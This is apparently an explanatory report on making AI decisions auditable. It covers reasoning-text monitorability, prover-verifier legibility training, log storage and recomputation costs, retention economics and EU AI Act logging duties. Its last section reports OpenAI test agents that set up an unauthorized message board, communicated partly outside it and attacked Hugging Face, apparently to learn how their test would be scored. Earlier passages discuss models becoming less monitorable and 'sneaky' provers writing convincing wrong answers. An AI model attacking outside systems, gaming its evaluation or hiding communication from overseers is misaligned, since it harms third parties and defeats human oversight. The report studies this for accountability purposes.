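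Measuring monitorability this way also takes a lot of computation. An intervention evaluation with 500 problems requires 30,000 responses, each with its own reasoning text, before the monitor reads anything. Public evaluations save other developers the work of designing their own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them, with the same correction, to compare a model called Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size whose full reasoning text is available. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process evaluations.

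Scores from different studies may still not be comparable, because they depend on the monitor as well as the model being evaluated. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same formula, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as its main monitor, but treats monitorability as a property of the evaluated model alone. OpenAI found that more capable monitors generally did better at reading the same model. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models.

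### Training for answers that a weaker checker can follow

A reader may care more about whether a model's answer is right than about how the model reached it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied legibility at OpenAI using school mathematics problems. They call a solution legible if a reader can check whether it is correct, even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

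OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. They report that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

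To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computation. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier versions of the prover.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for convincing but incorrect solutions.

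The next verifier was trained on the sneaky solutions, so it had to learn to detect subtler mistakes. Over several rounds, people came to judge the helpful solutions more quickly and reliably. By the end, these solutions were as legible as those from before training and considerably more accurate.

However, the prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. That gap would be much larger than most of those between additive and opaque models on tabular data.

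The size of the verifier also mattered. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard for people to read. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have solved both problems.

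They also caution that their experiment may overstate the tax, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to prove it to the reader. They suggest letting one model reason in any form and having a second turn the result into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee tested this idea on similar problems with much smaller models. They trained a solver only for accuracy and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, but training discouraged it from making wrong answers convincing. The table gives each model's accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

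| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both aims | 22.3% |

Adding the translator changed the number of correct answers by about one problem, while training one model for both aims reduced accuracy by almost 35 percentage points. Kim and Lee note that the single model wrote its proof without reasoning first, which may partly explain its poor result. Translation generally made the solutions shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

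The translator avoids a loss of accuracy but adds computation and delay, because a second model has to write another solution after the first has finished. Like a post hoc explanation, a translation can give the model's answer but different reasons for it, since Kim and Lee require only that the final answers agree. That doesn't matter to a teacher checking a mathematics problem, but it would matter to an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her.

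### Reasoning in activations instead of words

A model can also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Ordinarily, it ends each step by choosing one token. If it has 100,000 tokens to choose from, that choice conveys at most about 17 bits of information. The activations behind the choice might contain 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits, though a network wouldn't use all of that capacity. Some designs therefore feed activations back into the network instead of turning them into words. Looped transformers, for example, pass activations through the same layers several times before choosing a token.

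A looped model could save money and time. Suppose an ordinary model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens, with one pass through its layers for each. If a looped model with the same layers needs four passes per token but reaches the same answer in 200 tokens, it makes 800 passes instead of 1,000. It uses 20% less computation, and the monitor has a fifth as much text to read. If it needs 300 tokens, it makes 1,200 passes and uses 20% more computation than the ordinary model. A fair comparison therefore counts passes as well as tokens, at equal accuracy. If looping makes the model more accurate, a developer that keeps all the reasoning in text also gives up that accuracy.

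The study of looped models measures the effect on readers by giving monitors the reasoning text alone, the actions alone or everything. The difference between the first two scores indicates how much the text adds. The study averages over only the questions on which the intervention seems to have had a positive effect. Guan and colleagues found that selecting questions by this rule alone includes many chance results, so small differences between looped and ordinary models would be weak evidence.

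Ordinary transformers also do some of their reasoning in activations. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predicted text better after pretraining also reasoned better without writing anything down. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. OpenAI considers the ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning text. Readable reasoning may also become relatively more expensive, since a developer would be paying for tokens the model no longer needs to reach its answer.

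Fortune (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra's reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Without such a standard, a developer that keeps its models' reasoning in text may have to compete with developers whose models are cheaper or faster because they don't reason in text.

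## How much a computation takes to store, and when to recompute it instead

Readable reasoning is useful in a later dispute only if someone has kept it. The text takes up little space, but the activations behind it take up so much that storing them can cost more than computing them did. A developer can instead keep the inputs and run the model again when someone asks, but the second run may not match the first.

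### What a developer can store

Suppose a language model has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each. A model of this shape has about 70 billion weights.

The smallest record a developer could keep of a computation is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. A SHA-256 hash, a common kind, takes up 32 bytes however large the file is. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. An auditor who received the hash of a loan application in March can therefore check in December that the lender's copy is unchanged, though she can't read the application from the hash.

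Storing the text takes about 4 bytes per token. The text includes the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so a reader can see what income the applicant stated and whether the model's written reasoning counted her debt twice.

An auditor who has the model's output scores for every possible token can see how close the model came to writing "approve" instead of "refuse". But a model may have more than 100,000 tokens to choose from, so a full set of scores takes up more than 200 KB for each token it writes. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shorter record that lists only the leading candidates, typically about 20, without their scores. The paper's estimate of about 1 KB of logs per token, even for the largest open models, is possible only with this shorter record. The record would show that "approve" was among the leading candidates, but not how close the model came to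 writing it. Adding the 20 scores would take another 40 bytes per token.

A researcher needs a model's activations to trace a circuit or apply a dictionary of features to a past answer. In a model with 80 layers, storing one list of 8,192 numbers per layer, at 2 bytes per number, takes 1.31 MB per token. This leaves out the numbers each layer computes internally that don't appear in its final list.

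A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights at one point in training. With a series of checkpoints, a developer could find out when the model began to count debts twice. Each checkpoint takes up 140 GB in this example, or about 420 GB if it includes the two extra numbers per weight that AdamW, a common training method, needs to resume.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the price of a 28-terabyte hard disk as about €500 in early 2026. The table uses that price for a model that writes a billion tokens a day in 500-token replies. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes (TB).

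| Record | Size per token | One day's records | Disk space for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash per reply | 0.06 bytes | 64 MB | 0.1 cents |
| Text | 4 bytes | 4 GB | 7 cents |
| Leading candidates | 1 KB | 1 TB | €18 |
| All output scores | 200 KB | 200 TB | €3,600 |
| Activations, one list per layer | 1.31 MB | 1.31 PB | €23,400 |

A checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights, takes up about €2.50 of disk space and serves for every decision that version of the model made. A lender that rents its model from another company usually can't keep a copy, so it depends on that company to preserve old versions.

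### Storage compared with computation

We can judge these amounts against the cost of generating the tokens. Cankaya and colleagues assume that one of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs generates 2,000 tokens a second, close to a rate that DeepSeek has reported. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues assume that such a GPU costs $2 an hour. At those rates, generating a billion tokens takes 139 GPU-hours and costs about $280. This is the cost of the computation, not the price a customer pays, and a slower model would cost more.

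If we treat a euro as roughly a dollar, storing the text on disk adds about 0.03% to the cost of generating it, and storing the leading candidates adds 6%. Storing the full scores costs 13 times as much as generating the text, and storing the activations costs 84 times as much.

These ratios fall if the developer deletes records after a short time and reuses the disk space. If a disk lasts five years and the developer keeps each day's records for 30 days, the same space can be used about 60 times. Storing one day's activations then costs €390 instead of €23,400, which is still more than the $280 it cost to compute them.

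Published estimates also suggest that text is cheap to store. In a working paper on how governments could check each other's compliance with rules on AI, Baker and colleagues estimate that storing what users send to a model and get back would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running it. They assume that the model has 70 billion weights and runs on an H100 GPU, and that a company stores the data for a month on solid-state disks costing $90 for 2 TB and replaces the disks after a year. Their formula gives nearly 0.02%, but they also assume that the GPU always works at full capacity, which understates the cost of running the model and so makes the percentage too high.

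Cankaya and colleagues estimate a much larger volume, 1,260 PB a year for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs. They assume that the data centre sends each token to the customer in its own package of about 200 bytes, mostly labels, and that the operator keeps every package for a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The two estimates are compatible, because Cankaya and colleagues allow for 100 times as many bytes per token and assume they are kept twelve times as long. They call their figure a pessimistic upper bound and note that the operator could reconstruct most of the packaging from the tokens. At 4 bytes per token, the same data centre would fill only about 25 PB a year, on disks costing €450,000. Both estimates count only the disks, and a company would also pay for servers, electricity and backup copies.

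### What a hash proves

A hash is evidence only if the company that keeps the record can't replace the hash. A lender that holds both could alter the record and calculate a new hash, so it has to give the hash to someone else when it makes the record, which cryptographers call a commitment. In Guo and colleagues' system, the company running the model sends a hash to the user with every reply. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices that hash everything leaving a data centre and send only the hashes to an inspector. The operator keeps the text and has to produce it if the inspector asks.

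People can sometimes guess what a hash stands for. If a lender commits to the single word "refuse", anyone can hash "approve" and "refuse" and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single Bitcoin-mining chip could try every three-token sequence from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens within a month. The usual remedy is to add a secret random number to the file before hashing it, as Guo and colleagues do. The lender later reveals the number with the file.

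One hash can cover a single token or a month of traffic. Hashing each token separately would take eight times as much space as the text itself, at 32 bytes per hash. Covering more text with each hash saves space but makes checking harder. Cankaya and colleagues describe a system that makes one hash for every 150 tokens. If it sends a reply of 120 tokens followed by one of 70, the first hash covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second. To check that hash, the operator has to reproduce both. With one hash a month, the operator would have to reproduce the whole month's traffic.

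A matching hash also doesn't show that the record was true when the provider made it. A provider could run a cheaper model than the one it promised, write down false results and commit to them. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore use the hash to check whether the stored numbers have changed, then rerun part of the computation to check whether those numbers were right.

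### What a second run needs

To repeat a model's computation, a developer needs the prompt and the exact version of the model. Most language models choose at random among the likely tokens, so to get the same choices again, the developer also has to keep the seed, the number the program uses to generate those choices.

Even then, the two runs may differ, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can vary with the chip and the software.

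Servers usually process customers' requests in batches, and the order can also depend on how many requests are in the batch. The batch has a larger effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Baker and colleagues point out that when one expert is busy, the program may send a token to another. The answer to one loan application could then depend on which other requests arrived at the same moment. Repeating the whole batch removes the difference, but the lender must then also keep the other customers' requests, which adds to the privacy problem.

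A tiny rounding error usually doesn't change the text. But if "approve" and "refuse" have almost equal scores, it can reverse their order, and everything the model writes after that point may differ too. Close decisions are therefore the hardest to reproduce, and they are often the ones people want to examine.

### Whether exact reruns are practical

Guo and colleagues consider it infeasible to reproduce a language model's run exactly. Baker and colleagues list six reasons why runs differ and think each has a fairly simple remedy. They suggest fixing the random seed, repeating whole batches, and using whole numbers instead of decimals, because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. They also suggest using the same rules for division and for numbers that grow too large to store. Hardware faults are so rare that repeating a suspicious calculation should be enough.

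Guo and colleagues disagree with Baker and colleagues partly because they consider whole-number arithmetic inefficient on modern GPUs. They are also writing about commercial services as they now operate, while Baker and colleagues describe how a service could operate if governments required it. Cankaya and colleagues cite more recent work showing that many fast systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. To make use of this, an operator would have to log the contents of each batch, the software versions, how it divided the work among GPUs, and the seeds. An auditor would also need the same hardware, or software that imitates it exactly, which may be difficult to get by the time a case reaches court.

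Developers can also rewrite the software so that it always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch. This may slow the model, since a GPU can work faster when it adds numbers in whatever order they become available. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has released such software for one of its leading models, with "supposedly minimal" loss of speed, but they give no measurement.

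Even a small loss of speed could cost more than storage. In our example, a 1% slowdown would cost about $2.80 a day, forty times as much as disk space for the text. A 7% slowdown would cost more than buying the disks for the leading candidates. The developer pays for the slowdown on every token, including those nobody ever examines.

### Checking a run that does not match exactly

If the developer has stored the text, a second run can follow the recorded tokens, as Guo and colleagues have it do. The model still calculates its scores at each step, but the program continues with the token that the original run chose. A rounding error at one step therefore can't change the later tokens, and an auditor can compare the two runs token by token.

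This kind of rerun can also be faster than the original run, because a model that already has the whole text can process many tokens at once. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier method, TopLoc, that saves time this way.

To find out how large the differences normally are, the researchers compared ordinary runs of several models with a more precise reference. They measured how much probability would have to move between tokens to turn one run's prediction into the other's. For LLaMA3-70B, which has the same shape as our example, this amount exceeded 10 percentage points for only 0.017% of tokens. The share rose to 1.7% when they used a version of the model with less precise numbers, and to 11% when they substituted a much smaller model.

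An auditor can therefore catch a provider that often uses a cheaper model. The method is much weaker for a single decision. Guo and colleagues set their threshold to wrongly accuse an honest provider in no more than about 1 in 100,000 requests. At that threshold, they detected the less precise versions in only 1.3% to 10.3% of individual requests, depending on the model and the questions. They detected a substituted model in 42% or more. A regulator could still use the method by checking thousands of requests, but a court could not rely on it to settle a dispute over one loan.

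The logging slowed the models by 0.3% to 1.0%. The check takes much longer because it runs inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with. For LLaMA3-70B, it took about 400 times as long as the original answer, so checking a 10-second reply would take more than an hour. Guo and colleagues consider this acceptable because they would check fewer than 1 request in 100,000.

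### Storing only block boundaries

A developer can also store some activations and recompute the rest. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the model and the input to a group of layers are enough to recompute the activations inside the group. Jin and colleagues call such a group a block and store only the activations that pass between blocks.

If we divide the 80 layers of our example into blocks of 16, there are six boundaries, including the start and the end. The developer stores 6 lists of numbers per token instead of 80, so each token takes about 98 KB instead of 1.31 MB. A day's records then need about €1,760 of disk space instead of €23,400. To recover the activations at layer 37, a researcher loads the stored output of layer 32 for all the tokens so far and runs only five layers.

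Storing the boundaries saves the researcher from running the first 32 layers, which is a small saving for the space they take up. Jin and colleagues stored them for another reason, to let customers check the work of a company that keeps its model secret. The check has to run in a secure enclave, and theirs had only 16 GB of memory, too little for a large model but enough for one block at a time.

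They applied the method to fine-tuning, in which a provider continues training an existing model on a customer's data. Here the record must also include the gradients, which are the numbers the training program uses to adjust the weights, and occasional checkpoints. A block covers several layers over several training steps, and the total storage is:

(checkpoints × checkpoint size) + (boundaries × steps × size of the activations and gradients at one boundary)

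Larger blocks reduce the number of boundaries. Spacing the checkpoints further apart reduces the first term, but a researcher must then repeat more training steps to reach the point she wants. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, trained on 2,048 examples.

| Size of block | Storage | Extra training time | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, 1 step | 553 GB | 64% | too large for the enclave |
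| 2 layers, 4 steps | 304 GB | 28% | 30 seconds |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 206 GB | 17% | 78 seconds |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 179 GB | 11% | 122 seconds |

The best of these settings cut storage by two-thirds compared with checking whole steps. Without any records, the training run took less than two minutes. At the prices above, 179 GB of disk space costs about €3.20, while two minutes on a GPU cost about 7 cents. A developer who only wanted to be able to study the training run later would do better to keep the data and settings and repeat the run, provided it gave the same result.

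Calculating hashes took up much of the extra training time, because training has to stop until the GPU finishes them. Recording ordinary answers added less overhead. For the two language models that Jin and colleagues tested, it took 0.84 to 3.75 MB per request and slowed the models by 4% to 15%. That is still much slower than Guo and colleagues' logging, which hashes far less data.

The customer doesn't have to check every block. Each block's output has to match the next block's input, and the chain starts from a published hash of the original model and the customer's own data. A provider that cheats therefore leaves at least one block whose results don't follow from its inputs. The provider has to commit to all its hashes before it learns which blocks the customer will check.

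The customer needs to check more blocks if the provider cheated less widely. Jin and colleagues calculate that if the provider skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking a random 5% of the blocks would reveal it 87% of the time. If the provider altered a tenth of the model's weights in a single step, the customer would have to check half of the blocks to have an even chance of finding out.

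Rounding limits this method as well. Jin and colleagues compare each recomputed block with the stored numbers and accept small differences. But at 2 bytes per number, the rounding errors in ordinary answers were so large that a provider could have hidden deliberate changes among them. The researchers recommend at least 4 bytes per number for such checks, which would double the storage in our example. A developer who has to rebuild a missing checkpoint must reproduce it exactly, because a single changed digit produces a different hash, and the hash doesn't show how large the change was.

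### When to store and when to recompute

A developer who cares only about cost should store a record when

chance of inspection × cost of recomputation > cost of storage

The chance of inspection is the share of replies for which someone will eventually want the record. The table uses the rule to show how large that share must be before storage is cheaper than recomputing in our example, where generating a day's replies costs $280 and a disk lasts five years. The three-year column matches the minimum time that Colorado's statute requires lenders to keep their compliance records.

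| Record | Kept for 30 days | Kept for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the replies | 0.0004% | 0.015% |
| Leading candidates | 0.1% | 4% |
| All output scores | 21% | never |
| Activations, one list per layer | never | never |

"Never" means that storage costs more even if someone inspects every reply. The rule doesn't apply to the prompt, which no computation can recover once the lender has deleted it. The actual thresholds for scores and activations are probably higher, since a model that already has the text can process it more quickly. By Baker and colleagues' formula, a GPU working at full capacity could process a billion tokens for about $39. At that cost, storing all the output scores for even 30 days would cost more than recomputing them.

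Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a company has falsified 0.1% of its records, an inspector who checks 3,200 of them at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records there are. Our example produces 2 million replies a day, so 3,200 checks a day would cover only 0.16% of them. Checking that many is enough to justify keeping the text, and keeping the leading candidates for 30 days.

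Some replies are also more likely to be inspected than others. A refused applicant is more likely to complain than a successful one, so a lender could keep fuller records of refusals. For random checks, Baker and colleagues suggest that the company first hand over hashes of all its data, and that the inspector then choose which items the company must keep. If the company knew the choice earlier, it could take more care with those items than with the rest.

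These thresholds include only the cost of computing time for a rerun. An isolated dispute may also require an engineer to find the old version of the model and set up compatible software and hardware. The activations for one 500-token reply take up 655 MB and cost about 0.7 cents to store for three years. If the engineer's time costs €100 per rerun, storing the activations becomes cheaper once people inspect more than about 1 reply in 14,000, although storage is never cheaper in the table. But a company with 2 million replies a day would spend about €14,000 to store each day's activations, so it would probably do better to automate the reruns.

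The rule also assumes that recomputation gives the same answer as the original run. If the model version or the contents of the batch are gone, the developer can't recover them with more computation. How much to spend on storage then depends on what the record would be worth in a dispute.

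## When a log is worth keeping

The longer a company keeps its logs, the more likely it is to have a record when someone needs it. But a larger log also leaves more for thieves to steal and for staff to read. A lender can weigh these effects, at least roughly, to choose a retention period (how long it keeps each record before deleting it).

### What a log is good for

A log is most obviously useful in a dispute. If a rejected loan applicant says the lender misread her income, an employee can look up the figure the model received and answer her in minutes.

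A log can also reveal faults that nobody would notice in a single decision. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Its logs may show that the system does worse on busy night shifts, so the hospital can retrain or adjust it.

A company can use its log to prove that it followed the rules, and a regulator can use it to find violations. Suppose a bank's loan officers have to check the model's recommendations. If the log records who reviewed each one and when, a regulator can see that an officer approved 200 in ten minutes and probably didn't read them. The log may also deter misconduct. An employee is less likely to override the model for a friend if the log records his name, he thinks someone will read it, and he knows he can't alter it.

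These uses require different records. To settle a dispute, the lender needs the entry for the applicant involved. A sample is often enough to find a fault. If a fault affects 1 decision in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 decisions will include about ten examples. But to compensate everyone the fault affected, the lender needs the complete log.

### Weighing the benefits against the costs

The value of a log over a year is roughly:

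expected uses × value per use − storage − expected harm from exposure − review

The expected harm is the yearly chance of a breach multiplied by the number of records the lender holds and the cost per record. Review is the staff time or computation needed to read the log.

Suppose a lender makes a million decisions a year. Applicants dispute 1,000 of them, and the log saves the lender €200 in each dispute, after the cost of finding and reading the entry. There is a 1% chance each year of a breach, which would cost €10 for every record the lender holds.

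If the lender keeps its logs for 12 months, it holds a million records at any time. The log saves €200,000 a year, and the expected harm is 1% × 1,000,000 × €10 = €100,000. Keeping them for six months halves the number of records to 500,000, and so halves the expected harm. If 90% of disputes arrive within six months, the log still saves €180,000 a year, so the lender is €30,000 a year better off with the shorter period.

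The table adds two more periods. It assumes that each quarter after a decision brings a third as many disputes as the quarter before: 675, 225, 75 and 25.

| Months kept | Disputes with a log | Savings | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 675 | €135,000 | €25,000 | €110,000 |
| 6 | 900 | €180,000 | €50,000 | €130,000 |
| 9 | 975 | €195,000 | €75,000 | €120,000 |
| 12 | 1,000 | €200,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |

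Keeping the log for another quarter adds €25,000 to the expected harm, so it is worthwhile only if that quarter brings at least 125 disputes. The third quarter brings 75, so keeping the log through it is not worthwhile.

Storage hardly affects the result. If each record takes up 100 KB, a million of them fit on less than €2 of disk space.

### What would change the answer

Keeping the logs for a full year becomes the better choice if any one of these assumptions changes enough:

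| Assumption | In the example | 12 months beats 6 if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disputes arriving after six months | 10% | above 25% |
| Savings per dispute | €200 | above €500 |
| Disputes per year | 1,000 | above 2,500 |
| Yearly chance of a breach | 1% | below 0.4% |
| Cost of a breach per record | €10 | below €4 |

The chance of a breach is probably the hardest of these to estimate, and a lender could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The savings per dispute may also differ between early and late disputes. A complaint about a mistyped income usually comes soon after the refusal, whereas a lawsuit may take much longer. Suppose ten of the 100 late disputes are lawsuits in which the log saves €5,000 each. Keeping the log for the late disputes then saves €68,000 instead of €20,000, which is more than the €50,000 of extra expected harm.

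Averages also hide how bad a breach would be. A breach would cost €10 million with a year of records and €5 million with six months. A small lender that could survive only the smaller loss should choose the shorter period, even if the longer one were slightly better on average.

The answer also depends on whose costs the lender counts. Applicants bear much of the harm when someone steals their financial details. If only €2 of the €10 falls on the lender, its own net value is €180,000 for 12 months and €170,000 for six, so it will keep the logs for a year even though six months is better overall. A lender that expects to lose its disputes may instead prefer to delete logs too early, because some entries would prove the applicant right. Lawmakers can set a minimum period to deal with early deletion and a maximum to deal with hoarding. Maximum periods come mostly from data-protection law.

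A lender can keep some records longer than others. Suppose it refuses 20% of applicants, and those applicants bring 95% of the disputes. If it keeps refusals for 12 months and approvals for six, it holds 600,000 records and has a log for 995 disputes. The net value is €139,000, which is more than it would get by using either period for all records. It could also keep a random 1% of all decisions for three years to look for faults that develop slowly. That would add 24,000 records and only €2,400 a year in expected harm.

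### What the EU's AI Act requires

According to National Law Review, the EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for the logs of high-risk systems, which include AI for credit assessment. The Act places separate duties on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model has both sets of duties.

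The provider has to design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a credit model has no such list and must work out which events are relevant.

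Article 19, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same rule for deployers. Both articles let other laws set a different period and allow banks to keep the logs with the documentation that EU financial law already requires.

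Each company has to keep only the logs it controls. If a bank's credit model runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the detailed log while the bank holds little more than the scores. The bank would then need the provider's help to respond to a dispute, so it should settle the terms of access to the log in the contract.

In the lender example, the legal minimum happens to be the best of the four periods. A three-year minimum would have made the log a net loss of €100,000 a year, at least by the lender's own figures. Legislators might still choose a long period because of benefits the lender doesn't count, such as applicants discovering years later that a model discriminated against them. The Act's phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" allows this, since six months would be short for a 25-year mortgage.

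None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The regulation's stated reasons are that the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late, and that starting on time risked significantly increasing companies' costs.

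The Act will apply to systems already in use by the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that puts a credit model into service in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the logging rules. This gives lenders a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when a redesign would improve it.

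### What system logs leave out

A log can satisfy Article 12 and still be of little use in a dispute. A typical log records inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that these records are not enough when people and AI systems make decisions together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to a person not checking output they should have checked.

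The paper proposes a minimum set of extra log entries to record when authority passed from the system to a person or back, the system's intended and actual roles, when someone checked its work, how people corrected misunderstandings, and who made the final decision. Suppose a credit model recommends refusal and a loan officer confirms it four seconds later. An ordinary log would show the score and the refusal. The extra entries would also show that the model was meant to provide advice but in practice made the decision.

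The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. These examples show what the entries would contain, but not how often such entries would change the outcome of a dispute.

Lawyers could also question whether Article 12 requires these entries. It requires the names of the people who verified a result only for biometric identification, which suggests that its drafters did not intend to require them for other systems. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) relies instead on Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The paper accepts that a bare log may meet part of the duty to record. But if nobody can tell from the log whether an officer could have overruled the model, the bank can't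 use it as evidence that he could. Even a well-structured log is only evidence of oversight and does not replace it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats recording and oversight as separate duties, and quotes a security standard that requires logs of critical actions to include who approved them.

Recording what staff do can cost far more than recording what the system does. If a loan officer earning €40 an hour spent 30 seconds on a note about every decision, a million notes would take about 8,300 hours and cost €333,000, which is more than the log saves in the example. Notes on refusals alone would cost about €67,000. If officers overruled the model in 2% of cases and wrote notes only on those, the cost would fall to €6,700. Software can record who opened a file and for how long at almost no cost, but the log would then also record how the staff work.

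*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source program that records what goes into and comes out of a language model. The company's developers already wanted the tool to find bugs and investigate customers' complaints, so the same log served two purposes. The log identified the customer organisation but not the person who checked a result. To identify that person, the company would have had to rebuild parts of its login and logging systems, and the change might have conflicted with privacy.

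### Costs for small firms

Setting up a log costs almost the same however many decisions it will cover, so the cost weighs most heavily on small firms. Suppose setup takes €20,000 of engineers' time. The lender with a million decisions a year recovers this in less than two months. A lender with 5,000 decisions a year and the same rates of dispute and breach gains €650 a year from its log, so it would need about 31 years. It would keep a log only if the law required it or the log had other uses, such as finding bugs.

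There is little direct evidence on these costs. Regulation 2026/1744 states that the burden of complying with the AI Act has been "heavier than expected", but it attributes this mainly to delays in standards and in setting up authorities, and gives no figure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the regulation simplifies documentation duties for small and medium-sized firms and for "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown that category. The regulation also lowers the maximum fine for small mid-caps.

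*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, written for the Act's original deadline, suggests that the main difficulty for small deployers is organisation, not software. It argues that to prove human oversight they need to name the reviewer, define when that person must intervene and who receives reports of problems, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An organisational chart, which many would offer as proof, is not enough. Deployers also need proof that they keep their logs for the required time.

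### How investigators used OpenAI's records

An attack in July 2026 shows what people can learn from a very large set of records, and how much work that takes. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands and using other software. OpenAI was recording what the agents did but, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), did not know about the attack while it was happening.

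OpenAI investigated the incident itself and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also invited in two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

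The investigators worked from two main sources. The first was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. It had 1.2 million relevant entries, but most were fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into over 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning text. Many were millions of tokens long.

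The investigators used these records to establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so learn how the agents divided the work. Judging by the reasoning text, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their test, not to steal the answers. That motive would have been much harder to infer from their actions alone.

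To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that wrote each one. They found the action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the second figure could be off by about five percentage points either way.

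The transcripts did not give the time of each action, and OpenAI said it did not have the time or computing power to reconstruct this information, so the investigators had to estimate it. Recording the time would have taken about 8 bytes per action. Some activity was also lost when the agents' working environments reset, and some agents had communicated outside the board. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

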